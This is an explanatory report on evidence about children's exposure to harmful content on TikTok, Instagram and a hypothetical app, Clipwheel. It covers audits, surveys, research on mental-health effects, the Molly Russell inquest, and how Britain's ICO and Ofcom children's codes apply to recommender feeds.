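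Searching weakened the protection. When the accounts searched for terms such as "casino", "blood" and "lose weight", 35% to 56% of the results were harmful, and the 13-year-olds' accounts received nearly as much adult-only material as the adults' accounts. High rates are expected for such terms, but the researchers saw no warnings or blocks. In the earlier Italian audit, TikTok sometimes blocked searches for "alcohol" on minors' accounts but returned results for the Italian "alcol".

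After the searches, the feeds returned to roughly their earlier mix. Saffari and Pierri conclude that search, rather than the recommender, was the main route to harm in their audit. But their script left each video within about a second, so the recommender had almost no sign of interest to amplify. In the test by Jamie and colleagues, when accounts lingered on mental health videos, these soon made up about 45% of their feeds. Saffari and Pierri's conclusion therefore applies only to children who search and then swipe past everything, and few children do that.

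### What a comparison account can show

Comparing two accounts that differ only in stated age can show the effect of stated age, but chance can also make their feeds very different. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts that did exactly the same things and compared the hashtags in their feeds. The average similarity was 10%, where 100% means identical. In the Italian audit, the median 13-year-old account saw 2.3% harmful videos, but two of the ten saw about 14% and 25%, so a test using only one of those two would have given a very different result.

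Neither account shows how much harm the algorithm adds, because the algorithm chooses the clips for both. If 12% of the clips in each Clipwheel feed are harmful, the algorithm might be tripling exposure or reducing it. To find out, the researcher needs a third account with the same age and script but a non-personalised feed, such as the newest clips in the library. If 4% of the clips in that feed are harmful, personalisation adds 8 percentage points for a user who behaves as the script does. The script fixes what to search for and when to stop, whereas a real girl decides these things herself.

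The supply of videos also affects what accounts see. In the scrolling test, Saffari and Pierri found that 41.7% of the videos shown only to Italian accounts were harmful, compared with 19.2% of the videos shown to accounts in both Italy and another country. So Italy's high rates come mainly from videos that circulate only there. Italians may be posting more of this material, or TikTok may be moderating Italian less thoroughly, but researchers cannot tell which from test accounts.

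### How long do the findings last?

Most of the best-known audits, several of which Eltaher and colleagues review, date from before 2025. Amnesty International ran 40 TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds and reported that, within five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that TikTok showed its test accounts suicide content within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within eight minutes. However, researchers who watched 600 videos through five accounts posing as 13-year-old girls found no weight-loss content. Amnesty published new evidence on TikTok in 2025, but the newer audits do not repeat these earlier tests because they use different scripts, labels and countries.

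Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier studies of how TikTok personalises feeds in general, not studies of children's accounts. The work took about nine person-months. One study's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to another study's code was broken. TikTok's pages had also changed, and about one video in four was now an advert.

The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in early 2025 watch time had the most influence. It is unclear whether this was because TikTok had changed or because the test had. TikTok banned five accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards. When the researchers requested the accounts' data, most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing, so the recommender may never have used them. Feeds in different countries looked very different when the researchers compared all the hashtags,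 but fairly similar when one matching hashtag was enough.

Results can change within months, even in a single study. In January 2026, about 24% of the videos shown to Saffari and Pierri's accounts for 13-year-olds in France and Sweden were harmful. In April, before any searches, the share was between 9% and 19% for accounts for 13- and 16-year-olds in those countries. Small samples may explain some of the drop.

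### What real teenagers see and report

Companies can study real children's feeds directly, as Meta did in an internal study described in Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then sampled the posts they had seen over three months. Its researchers looked for posts that prominently showed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image.

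Such posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad had seen, and 3.3% of what the others had seen, according to 段智恆's summary of the story for the Taiwanese news site cnyes. For someone who views 200 posts a day, that is 21 instead of about seven. Posts that Meta classed as mature, risky, violent or distressing made up 27% of what the unhappy group saw, almost double the share for the rest. Meta's researchers stressed that this was only a correlation and that some teenagers may have looked for the material. The study does not establish whether such posts damage health, but it does show that exposure is uneven among real users, which an average from test accounts would hide.

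Surveys cover experiences that a scripted account rarely has, such as messages from strangers. In 2021 Instagram ran a survey called BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports that it drew 270,000 responses, and that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. About 8% of that age group had seen someone on Instagram harm themselves or threaten to, according to Shepparton News. Both percentages are self-reported, and Meta has pointed out that it did not review the posts themselves.

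In slides that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) explained that its other main measure focused on content that broke its rules, while the survey also covered other causes of bad experiences. Both kinds of figure can be correct even when they seem to conflict. For example, if one clip in a thousand on Clipwheel shows self-harm, a girl who watches 1,400 clips a week has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta consultant, argued that the company's low figures for rule-breaking content showed that its definitions were wrong. Meta replied, in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), that it acts on both kinds of measure.

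Facebook's older internal research asked teenagers how Instagram affected them instead of what they saw on it. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published the finding that, according to 32% of teenage girls, Instagram deepened their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their bodies. Facebook objected, in notes added to slides from its research on teenagers, that the answers were subjective and could not support claims about cause.

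### How a safety score can improve while exposure stays the same

Regulators increasingly treat exposure scores as evidence that a platform complies with the law, which gives companies a reason to improve the score in the easiest way. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses one way to do this, which is to show a different version of the same harmful item.

Suppose 30% of the clips that Clipwheel shows to 14-year-olds promote extreme dieting. An auditor's classifier scores these clips 0.9 out of 1 when the caption is blunt, such as "500 calories a day", and 0.1 when it is mild, such as "my week in food". If all the diet clips have blunt captions and all other clips score zero, the average score is 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. If Clipwheel then switches to mild captions, the average falls to 0.03, although the 14-year-olds see as many diet clips as before.

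Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group versions that mean the same thing and give every version the highest score in its group. Both captions then score 0.9, and the average stays at 0.27 whichever one Clipwheel uses. They also require a sound metric to put a ceiling on real exposure, whatever the platform does:

H ≤ M/α + η

H is the true share of recommendations that are harmful, and M is the corrected audit score. To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these, so α reflects the kind of harm the classifier detects worst. The term η allows for mistakes in grouping and labelling.

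In the paper's main example, α is 0.85, the regulator accepts any score up to 0.20, and there are no labelling mistakes. The ceiling is 0.20/0.85 = 0.235, so at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful. An allowance of 0.05 for mistakes would raise that to 28.5%. Without the correction, the auditor would have to divide by the lowest score of any harmful version, 0.10, giving a ceiling of 200%, which rules out nothing. In a simulation with the same limit, a platform seeking the most engagement could pass the uncorrected test with an entirely harmful feed. Under the corrected test, the harmful share fell to 7.4%.

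The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The auditor must publish the groups and the scoring rules before the platform responds. The allowance for mistakes must cover the worst case, because a company could fill its feed with the few harmful clips the auditor wrongly cleared. The classifier must also detect at least one version of every kind of harm. If the best score in some group is 0.05, the ceiling becomes 0.20/0.05 = 4, which guarantees nothing. None of the audits of children's feeds comes close to meeting these conditions, and Burnat and Davidson tested their method only on artificial data.

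Their proof also leaves out other ways to cheat, such as inventing new versions or lobbying for lenient rules. A company might recognise test accounts and show them a cleaner feed. There's no evidence that TikTok has done this, but its bans show that it can spot some test accounts. Asking children directly avoids that problem. Revealing Reality (2025) surveyed 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17 about the harmful content they had seen. The survey finished in June 2025, a month before Britain's new child-safety duties took effect. If researchers repeat it with the same questions, they can check whether children report seeing less of this content, regardless of the platforms' own scores.

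## Does this exposure harm children's health?

Even an accurate count of harmful clips cannot show whether they make children ill. Meta found that teenagers unhappy with their bodies had seen more body-focused posts, but even this does not establish whether the posts caused the unhappiness.

Arguments about social media and health often fail to separate four claims. For Clipwheel, these are that the 14-year-olds who use the app most are less well than those who use it least, that using the app makes them less well, that particular clips or features cause the harm, and that a redesigned app would leave them healthier. A survey can show that heavy users are less well. To show that the app is the cause, researchers have to follow children over time or, better, run an experiment. Showing that a redesign helps requires testing the redesigned app.

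### Heavy users are slightly less well

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) pooled 153 studies that followed children over time, 69 of them on social media. The children's average age was about 13. Social media use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.12. A correlation of 0 means two things do not rise and fall together at all, and 1 means they do so perfectly.

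Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.1 between screen time and depression therefore accounts for 1% of the differences between children in depression, and a correlation of 0.09 for slightly less. Suppose we split a year group into two equal halves, heavier and lighter users. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53% of the heavier users will be in the more depressed half of the year, compared with 47% of the lighter users, so screen time is a poor way to identify which children are depressed.

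Other reviews have also found a small link. In *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) describe their analysis of 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24, which found only a very weak link between time spent on social media and symptoms of anxiety or depression.

The results of the studies behind the average also vary far more than chance would explain. Teague and colleagues found a stronger link with depression at ages 12 to 15 than at ages 6 to 11. For some other outcomes, lower-quality studies found larger effects, but the link with depression remained when the researchers included only good-quality studies.

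### What a small average can hide

Suppose Clipwheel lowers the well-being of 5% of its 14-year-old users by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) and doesn't affect the rest. A harmed child who started in the middle of her year group would drop below about 69% of her classmates. The average loss across all these 14-year-olds would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations, which most researchers would call negligible. But if Clipwheel had 150,000 users of that age, it would have seriously harmed 7,500 of them.

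An ordinary trial would miss this, because researchers would need about 25,000 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.025. They would need far fewer if they could identify the vulnerable 5% in advance and study them separately.

A tiny average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few children, no harm to any, or harm to some and benefit to others. We need evidence about particular groups to tell which is true.

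### Which comes first, the scrolling or the distress?

A girl who is depressed in September may scroll more that autumn and still be depressed in March. A researcher who compares her autumn scrolling with her mood in March will find a link, even if the scrolling had no effect on her mood. Researchers usually address this by adjusting for mood in September. Only about a fifth of the results that Teague and colleagues pooled were adjusted this way, so their review is much better evidence that the two are linked than that one causes the other.

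The same doubt applies to their figures for different follow-up periods. The link between social media and depression was about 0.12 in studies lasting up to a year and 0.03 in studies lasting more than three years. The effect may fade, or short studies may mostly measure distress that was already there.

Some studies have found that distress comes before heavier social media use. In older research by Heffer and colleagues, social media use did not predict later depressive symptoms in adolescents or college students, but more symptoms predicted more use among adolescent girls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Data Show No Evidence That Teens’ Social Media Use Predicts Depression*. Sarah Coyne of Brigham Young University compared the same teenagers across years. She told Theravive, a therapy website, that depression and anxiety did not worsen when an individual's use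 went up, or improve when it went down. Simply Psychology's *Teen Screen Time* describes a 12-month follow-up in which each extra daily hour of screen time was associated with about 0.15 more points on a depression scale a year later, but with no change in anxiety.

The age at which children get their first smartphone may also matter. *Child safety online* (Fegert and Melchior, 2026), the report of the EU's expert panel, cites research in which children who got their first smartphone at 12 had a higher risk of depression a year later than those who got one at 13. But parents who wait another year may differ from other parents in many ways that also affect a child's health.

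Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, which created conditions closer to an experiment. The economist Luca Braghieri and two colleagues compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived, and found that it worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. *Let's Stop Shaming Teens About Social Media Use*, a sceptical article by the educators' association ASCD, objects that students at the first colleges to get Facebook had worse mental health to begin with. This objection is weaker because the economists measured changes within each college, though it would matter if mental health at those colleges was already getting worse faster. The article's other objection is harder to answer, which is that the Facebook of 2004 had little in common with TikTok and its users were college students rather than 14-year-olds.

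### What happens when people cut down?

A randomised trial assigns people at random to cut down or not, so the two groups should start out equally distressed. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four such experiments from Carleton University in Canada, with more than 870 young adults in total. In the first three, the researchers asked some participants to limit their three main social apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks, and checked screenshots of the iPhone's usage records. Across the four experiments, limits of 30 or 60 minutes did not improve mental health.

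Most participants, however, went over their caps. In the first three experiments, they cut their social media use from nearly three hours a day by only 12 to 29 minutes, a sixth at most. The experiments are therefore good evidence that telling young adults to cut down doesn't help them much, but they provide little evidence about the effect of actually going from three hours to thirty minutes.

Earlier trials were more encouraging. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. Loneliness fell, as did depression among students who had started with high depression scores. The students in the trial had averaged only about an hour a day beforehand, which made the limit much easier to keep. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) also reports benefits in a trial of 220 young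 people who were already distressed. These results fit the idea that a vulnerable minority gains the most from cutting back.

Reviews that pool the trials tend to find a small benefit. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* combined ten trials with 1,491 participants. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found a modest average gain in well-being, though Dolan notes that other reviews put the effect near zero. Participants in all of these trials know whether they are cutting down, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do.

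Participants' expectations are a bigger problem when a study has no control group, as in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025), which followed 373 young adults. After a one-week break from social media, their symptoms of depression had fallen by 24.8%, anxiety by 16.1% and insomnia by 14.5%. Several psychologists quoted in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) thought the study was of limited value because the participants had chosen to take the break.

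Most of these trials provide little evidence about 14-year-olds. Burnell and colleagues pooled only samples of adults or college students, with an average age of 23. A child whose whole class uses an app might lose or gain more by leaving it than a graduate would.

A few experiments have enrolled minors. Danish researchers randomly assigned 89 families, with 181 children, either to carry on as usual or to give up nearly all leisure screen use for two weeks. Parents rated their children's emotional and behavioural difficulties, which fell by about half a standard deviation more in the families that gave up screens. That is a large effect, but the parents knew which group they were in, and the ban covered television and games as well as social media.

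In Britain the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study of 13- to 17-year-olds. According to ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*, 309 households spent a month trying one of three restrictions: 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or the removal of selected apps. Teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep and concentration and more time with their families. The study was qualitative, so its findings are families' impressions, with no effect size. Such impressions can be wrong. The ASCD article describes a study of more than 2,000 adolescents in North Carolina, over 90% of whom believed that digital technology was harming their daily lives. Researchers compared these beliefs with school records, clinical assessments and reported symptoms,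 and found no evidence of impairment.

Larger school trials should improve on this. *NOMO app and teenage social media use*, an entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, describes a trial of an app that rewards pupils aged about 13 to 15 for spending less time on their phones. The trial compares schools where pupils were to use the app from November 2025 to March 2026 with schools without it. Syfrah, which tracks clinical trials, lists an American field experiment with 11- to 14-year-olds that began in September 2024 and aims to enrol 500.

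The most ambitious trial is the IRL ("In Real Life") Trial in Bradford, in northern England. It will randomly assign 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 to either an app that caps their daily social media use or no limit, according to NIHR Yorkshire & Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*. The main outcome is anxiety. Because software enforces the cap, the pupils should find it harder to ignore than the young adults in the Carleton experiments did. Lightfoot and Lewer (2026), in *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*, expected the trial to start in September 2026 and produce results in spring or summer 2027. Even 4,000 pupils are far too few to detect an average effect of 0.025, so a null result would not rule out serious harm to a few.

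### Sleep

Time on an app is a crude measure, because an hour of football clips in the afternoon and an hour of self-harm videos at midnight count the same. Researchers have therefore also studied particular outcomes and the content or features that might cause them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that evening screen use harms sleep. Fegert and Melchior cite trials in which cutting screen use late in the evening, for example after 9 p.m., lengthened sleep and improved alertness the next day. They describe three ways screens might interfere with sleep: the child stays up to use them, the content is stimulating, and the light suppresses melatonin, the hormone that prepares the body for sleep. In the British pilots, the overnight curfew produced the most consistent reports of better sleep, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*.

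Most of this concerns screens in general. A girl loses the same sleep whether she watches a film or scrolls until midnight. Still, if Clipwheel's notifications and autoplay keep her up, switching them off at night could plausibly improve her health.

### Body image and eating disorders

The evidence is mostly correlational. Fegert and Melchior report that idealised images may add to dissatisfaction and shame about the body, especially among girls and from about the age of 10, and that channels promoting eating disorders may hinder recovery. Meta's study is consistent with this, but it did not include diagnoses. Many teenagers dislike their bodies without developing an eating disorder, so evidence that posts lower a girl's opinion of her looks does not by itself show that they cause eating disorders.

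The case for caution is strongest for girls who are already ill, because Fegert and Melchior think content encouraging eating disorders, self-harm or suicide is likely to worsen existing conditions. Recommender systems efficiently direct this content to them because they are the ones who watch it to the end.

### Self-harm and the Molly Russell inquest

Teague and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between social media use and self-injurious thoughts and behaviour, but the margin of error ran from 0.01 to 0.27, so the true correlation could be close to zero or among the larger ones in their review. The link was not among those that held when they kept only good-quality studies. Fegert and Melchior cite research suggesting that exposure to self-harm and suicide content can lead to imitation. They also point out that teenagers may post such content to seek support, which they sometimes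 get.

The best-documented case is Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. Her inquest, which ended in September 2022, examined what she had seen online. Of the roughly 16,300 posts she saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, some 2,100 (about one in eight, or a dozen a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the material had probably contributed more than minimally to her death. He also found that the platforms' algorithms had at times led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for.

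An inquest can examine one life in more detail than any survey can, and this one linked a record of recommended posts to a death. But nobody can observe what would have happened to Molly without the posts, and the coroner had to decide only whether they contributed to her death, not whether they were the main cause. The finding supports the claim that recommended content can contribute to a depressed child's death, but it does not show how often that happens.

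### Support and connection

Fegert and Melchior acknowledge that researchers have studied the harms of social media much more than its benefits. They list benefits such as friendship, self-expression, learning and peer support. Gay and transgender teenagers may use social media to explore their identity or find health information without the risks of doing so in person, and children with disabilities may find it easier to express themselves there. These groups also face more abuse online, and in-person support may still help them more.

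Teenagers who post, comment and message tend to report greater well-being, while those who mainly scroll report more loneliness and depression. The pattern isn't consistent across studies, and loneliness may be a cause rather than an effect, since a lonely child has fewer people to message. But the pattern suggests that a rule that removed a child's group chat along with her feed could do her some harm. EMARKETER expects such restrictions to leave some teenagers isolated or anxious for a time, because many keep in touch with their friends through Snapchat.

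### Would a different design help?

The trials described above cut the time people spent on apps but did not change what their feeds recommended. Their results therefore don't show whether any effect came from seeing fewer diet clips, having fewer late nights or seeing friends more. This makes the case for redesign indirect: a feature keeps children scrolling, scrolling at night reduces sleep, and poor sleep damages health. Each step is plausible, but children might still stay up if a company removed the feature.

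Clipwheel could test this directly by picking 14-year-olds at random, turning off autoplay and night-time notifications for half of them, and comparing the two groups' sleep and mood a year later. Outsiders cannot run this test without the company's help, and Fegert and Melchior complain that researchers lack access even to the data platforms already hold. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned 14 scholars to recommend projects that would strengthen the causal evidence within two to three years.

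### Is social media a main cause of worsening mental health?

Cotton and Gleeson report that the share of Australians aged 16 to 24 with a mental disorder rose from 26% to 39% between 2007 and 2022. Smartphones spread over the same period. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, author of *The Anxious Generation*, argues that the two trends are linked. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, from his newsletter After Babel, sets out his view that social pressure and addictive design pull some teenagers, especially girls, into heavy use. He thinks comparison with others, perfectionism and the spread of emotions between friends then raise their risk of depression and anxiety.

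The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that where studies find a link over time, the problems tend to come first, and young people who have them then use social media more or differently. Ferguson (2026) writes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* that time on social media has a predictive value of "basically zero" once researchers account for personality, family and school. Teague and colleagues called the effects in their review small but meaningful, comparable to those of inactivity or a poor diet. But one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) took the same figures to mean that screens have little predictive role, and thought even those figures were probably too high.

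Haidt's side has a good answer to the small correlations. If everyone's friends move online and stop meeting after school, light users lose company too. A harm that fell equally on every child would produce no correlation between use and distress, and a trial in which one student leaves Instagram while her friends stay would not detect it. Sceptics object that this answer is hard to test. The argument therefore rests mainly on timing, and many things besides smartphones changed between 2007 and 2022.

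Current evidence falls well short of showing that social media is a main cause of the decline. It doesn't support the claim that social media harms nobody either, since distressed young people improved in some trials and the findings at Molly Russell's inquest also point to harm.

### How the Academy and the EU panel read the evidence

Two expert bodies reviewed this research in 2026, and neither waited for proof that this exposure causes harm. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026), which represents 67,000 children's doctors and surgeons, replaced its earlier guidance on media with a new policy statement. Its technical report, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (2026), calls screen time "just the tip of the iceberg" of what families experience. The Academy is most concerned about a business model that keeps children engaged as long as possible, which it believes can disrupt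 sleep, learning, physical health and mood. It wants companies to turn off autoplay by default, keep content about suicide and eating disorders away from minors, and let users switch off algorithmic feeds. It also thinks children can learn and make friends through media designed for their well-being.

That reading fits the weak results for time alone, but those results are not strong evidence about the effects of design. The Academy's announcement of its advice mentions no trial of the changes it asks for.

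The EU's Special Panel on Child Safety Online reported in July 2026 through its two chairs, Fegert, a child psychiatrist, and Melchior, a researcher at France's national health institute. They write that much of the evidence is correlational and allows no causal conclusions, and that distress and use increase each other, but they still find the evidence sufficient to justify action. They reject claims that social media causes "brain rot" and find no strong evidence that screen time causes short-sightedness. Their preface is less careful, stating as fact that addictive features amplify depression and anxiety, although the chapter on evidence mostly describes what "may" happen.

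The panel responds to this uncertainty by proposing that platforms show they are safe before children can use them, whereas European regulators must at present show that a platform is causing harm (Jahangir, 2026, *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children*). This is attractive because the companies hold the data and can run the experiments. But safety is also hard to prove. To rule out even the average loss of 0.025 standard deviations in the earlier example, Clipwheel would need a trial with at least 50,000 children, and although it has enough 14-year-old users to attempt one, a smaller rival would not.

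## What do Britain's two children's codes require?

Two British regulators have codes on how services like Clipwheel should treat children, whether or not a company has run such a trial. The ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code, also known as the Children's Code, governs what companies do with children's data. The codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, govern the harmful content that children come across.

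Britain has two codes largely for historical reasons. In 2018 it had a data protection regulator, the ICO, but none for harmful content on social media, and Baroness Beeban Kidron used that year's data protection bill to secure a code for children. According to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020), ministers promised the ICO a list of minimum topics for the code, including default privacy settings, location data and automated profiling. The Online Safety Act 2023 later gave Ofcom responsibility for harmful content. Ofcom published its children's codes in April 2025, and the duties took effect that July.

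Neither code is a statute, but ignoring either is risky. A company that departs from the ICO's code will find it harder to show that it obeyed data protection law, and courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services*, which applies to social media and video apps, works more like a safe harbour, because a company that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the matching duties. A company may choose other measures, but must then record how they meet those duties.

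The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom's limit is £18 million or 10% of revenue. A company with £10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to £400 million from the ICO or £1 billion from Ofcom.

### The fifteen standards for children's data

The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) contains fifteen standards. Under five of them, a company must make the child's best interests a primary consideration, assess the risks of its data use, match its protections to users' ages, keep to its own published rules, and avoid using children's data in ways known to damage their wellbeing. Under two more, it should collect as little data as it needs and share it only for a compelling reason. Selling the data is unlikely to qualify, according to a summary of later ICO guidance on Mondaq.

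Another four standards concern what the child reads and clicks. Privacy information must suit her age, she must be able to see when a parent is monitoring her, she must have prominent tools for making complaints and exercising her data rights, and the design must not nudge her towards weaker privacy. One covers connected toys. The remaining three, on default settings, location and profiling, affect feeds and apps most directly.

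The risk assessment is called a data protection impact assessment. Clipwheel's might record that the company logs how long users spend on each clip, that this could fill a vulnerable 14-year-old's feed with diet videos, and that the ranking software will therefore not use viewing time for clips about weight.

Settings must start at "high privacy" unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason for a different default. The girl's Clipwheel account would start private, with location switched off. If she turned location on, Clipwheel would have to show an obvious sign while tracking was active, and stop showing her location to others at the end of each session. The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2024) warns that a visible location can help online bullying lead to bullying in person.

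The nudge standard covers only nudges to hand over unnecessary data or weaken privacy. Clipwheel would breach it by asking "Make your account public?" above a large green "Yes" and a tiny grey "Not now". The standard does not cover a streak that brings a child back every day.

Services must also turn profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. The ICO's *Profiling for content delivery and service personalisation* gives three examples: preventing sexual exploitation, age assurance, and meeting a legal requirement such as safeguarding. Behavioural advertising always needs its own privacy setting because it funds the service but isn't part of it.

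The off-by-default rule still allows profiling in two cases. The ICO's *Profiling* explains that a child can turn profiling on if the company has suitable safeguards, which may include effective consent. A company also need not offer a switch where profiling is essential to the core service the child asked for, because she would have nothing to use without it. Clipwheel might argue that its personalised feed is the core service. That argument seems weak, because Clipwheel could still show her the newest clips from accounts she follows, as apps with a "following" tab do.

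If profiling is on, the company must protect the child from its harmful effects, particularly content that damages her health or wellbeing. The ICO considers some profiling fairly harmless, such as adding an animal theme to a closed children's site. It is much more concerned about feeds that gradually lead a child from her original interest to less suitable content, as Clipwheel's feedback loop led the girl from football to dieting.

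### What Ofcom's code says about feeds

Ofcom's measures for recommender systems follow the Online Safety Act's tiers of harmful content. The top tier, "primary priority content", consists of pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A company must keep this out of children's feeds altogether. The next tier, "priority content", includes violent, hateful and abusive material, bullying and dangerous challenges. The company can either leave this content out or give it low prominence, and it has the same choice for any other kind of harmful content identified in its risk assessment.

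These two measures apply to services of any size that children are likely to use, provided that the service recommends content to them and has a medium or high risk of the material in question. (A risk of bullying content alone does not trigger the second measure.)

A company can't wait for a moderator to confirm that a clip is harmful before acting. The measures cover content that the available information indicates is "potentially" harmful, so a cluster of user reports or a hashtag associated with harmful content could be enough. If a moderator later clears the clip, the company can recommend it normally again. *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025) describes the tighter rules for recommender systems as a major change from Ofcom's 2024 draft.

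The code also treats every British user as a child until a "highly effective" age check shows otherwise. The girl's friend who told Clipwheel she was 25 would get the same filtered feed as the girl, and so would a real 25-year-old who had not taken the check. Services that recommend clips and allow certain harmful content must use such checks. A company that bans this content and can remove it may be able to avoid the checks by filtering everyone's feed.

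A third measure requires companies to let children give negative feedback on recommended content. If a child marks a clip as unwanted, the company must remove it from her feed and make similar clips less likely to appear, without showing other users what she marked. The measure applies only to services that Ofcom defines as large, meaning those with more than seven million monthly users in Britain, even though a "show me less" button is one of the cheaper protections to build.

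A separate rule covers search. When a service becomes aware that a child has searched for terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, it must direct the child to suitable support as quickly as possible. This helps a child in distress more than an empty results page would.

The Act limits how far Ofcom can go, because the main duties to protect children from harmful content cover only risks that come from the nature of the content, not from the fact of its dissemination. The duties therefore apply to a video that encourages starvation, but not to a long run of harmless videos that keeps a child up until 2 a.m.

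### The additional safety measures

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed further changes to its codes. Under one proposal, services would not recommend material that showed signs of being illegal until someone had reviewed it, as Decision Marketing reported in *Ofcom: Online crackdown working*.

Ofcom decided on two of the proposals early. Its *Statement: Detecting intimate image abuse* confirmed that certain services should use hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive images. The other decision requires some services to have a plan for crises, such as the riots that followed the Southport murders in 2024. Ofcom said in its *Crisis response protocol* that it expected to settle most of the remaining proposals in autumn 2026. It announced stronger rules on child sexual abuse material on 16 November, in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child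 sexual abuse material online* (2026).

After Ofcom decides to amend a code, it must submit the amendment to the Secretary of State before the code changes. Its *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* would bring the crisis measures into force 21 days after issue. On that timetable, the rules announced on 16 November could not have been in force by 5 December 2026.

### Clipwheel under both codes

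Suppose Clipwheel's risk assessment finds a medium risk of eating-disorder, violent and bullying content. The table shows what each code then requires for the girl's account.

| On Clipwheel | ICO's data code | Ofcom's children's code |
|---|---|---|
| The feed ranks clips by what she has watched | Off at first, unless there is a compelling reason | Allowed |
| The next clip promotes starving | If profiling is on, Clipwheel must have measures against such effects | Clipwheel must keep it out of her feed |
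| The next clip shows a gory street fight | As above | Clipwheel must leave it out or give it low prominence |
| Her videos reveal where she is | Off by default | No measure |
| Classmates mock her in the comments | Clipwheel must enforce its own published rules | She must be able to turn off comments and block accounts |
| She wants fewer clips like this one | No specific standard | No duty, because Clipwheel has only two million users |
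| Autoplay runs past midnight | Restricted only if Clipwheel uses her data in a harmful way | No measure |

The codes overlap most on the starvation clip. The ICO would ask how Clipwheel used the girl's viewing history, while Ofcom would ask why the clip was in her feed. If Clipwheel stopped profiling her and showed the newest clips instead, it would satisfy the ICO's profiling standard. Its moderators would still need to act swiftly against the clip, because Ofcom requires that of every service children are likely to use.

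Ofcom wants companies to know who is a child, while the ICO wants them to collect little data. The codes allow for both aims, which could otherwise conflict. Ofcom tells companies to have regard to the ICO's code when they design age checks, and the ICO asks only for as much certainty about age as the risks justify.

Neither code directly requires Clipwheel to turn autoplay off at night. This is an obvious gap, because trials suggest that cutting late-evening screen use lengthens sleep. The ICO could act under its standard on harmful uses of data, but it would have to show that the company was using the girl's data to keep her watching.

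### Fines and investigations

The ICO's best-known fine for misusing children's data is the £12.7 million it imposed on TikTok in 2023. More than a million British children under 13 had used the app in 2020, against its rules. TikTok appealed, then dropped the appeal and agreed to pay in September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). The case shows that data protection law can be enforced against a large platform. It did not test the children's code, because it concerned events before September 2021, when companies had to start following the code.

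A better test is the investigation the ICO opened in March 2025 into how TikTok uses data about 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos. The News International reports that TikTok initially appealed against a formal demand for information about its use of this age group's data.

In the same month, the ICO (2025) published findings from a call for evidence on recommender systems. Respondents described companies collecting large amounts of data on children, explaining little about how they used it, and designing feeds to maximise time on the app. Some worried that information children had shared for school was shaping their recommendations. The ICO said the responses supported its existing concerns. But only 11 organisations commented on recommender systems, and the ICO gathered opinions for this exercise without inspecting any company's software.

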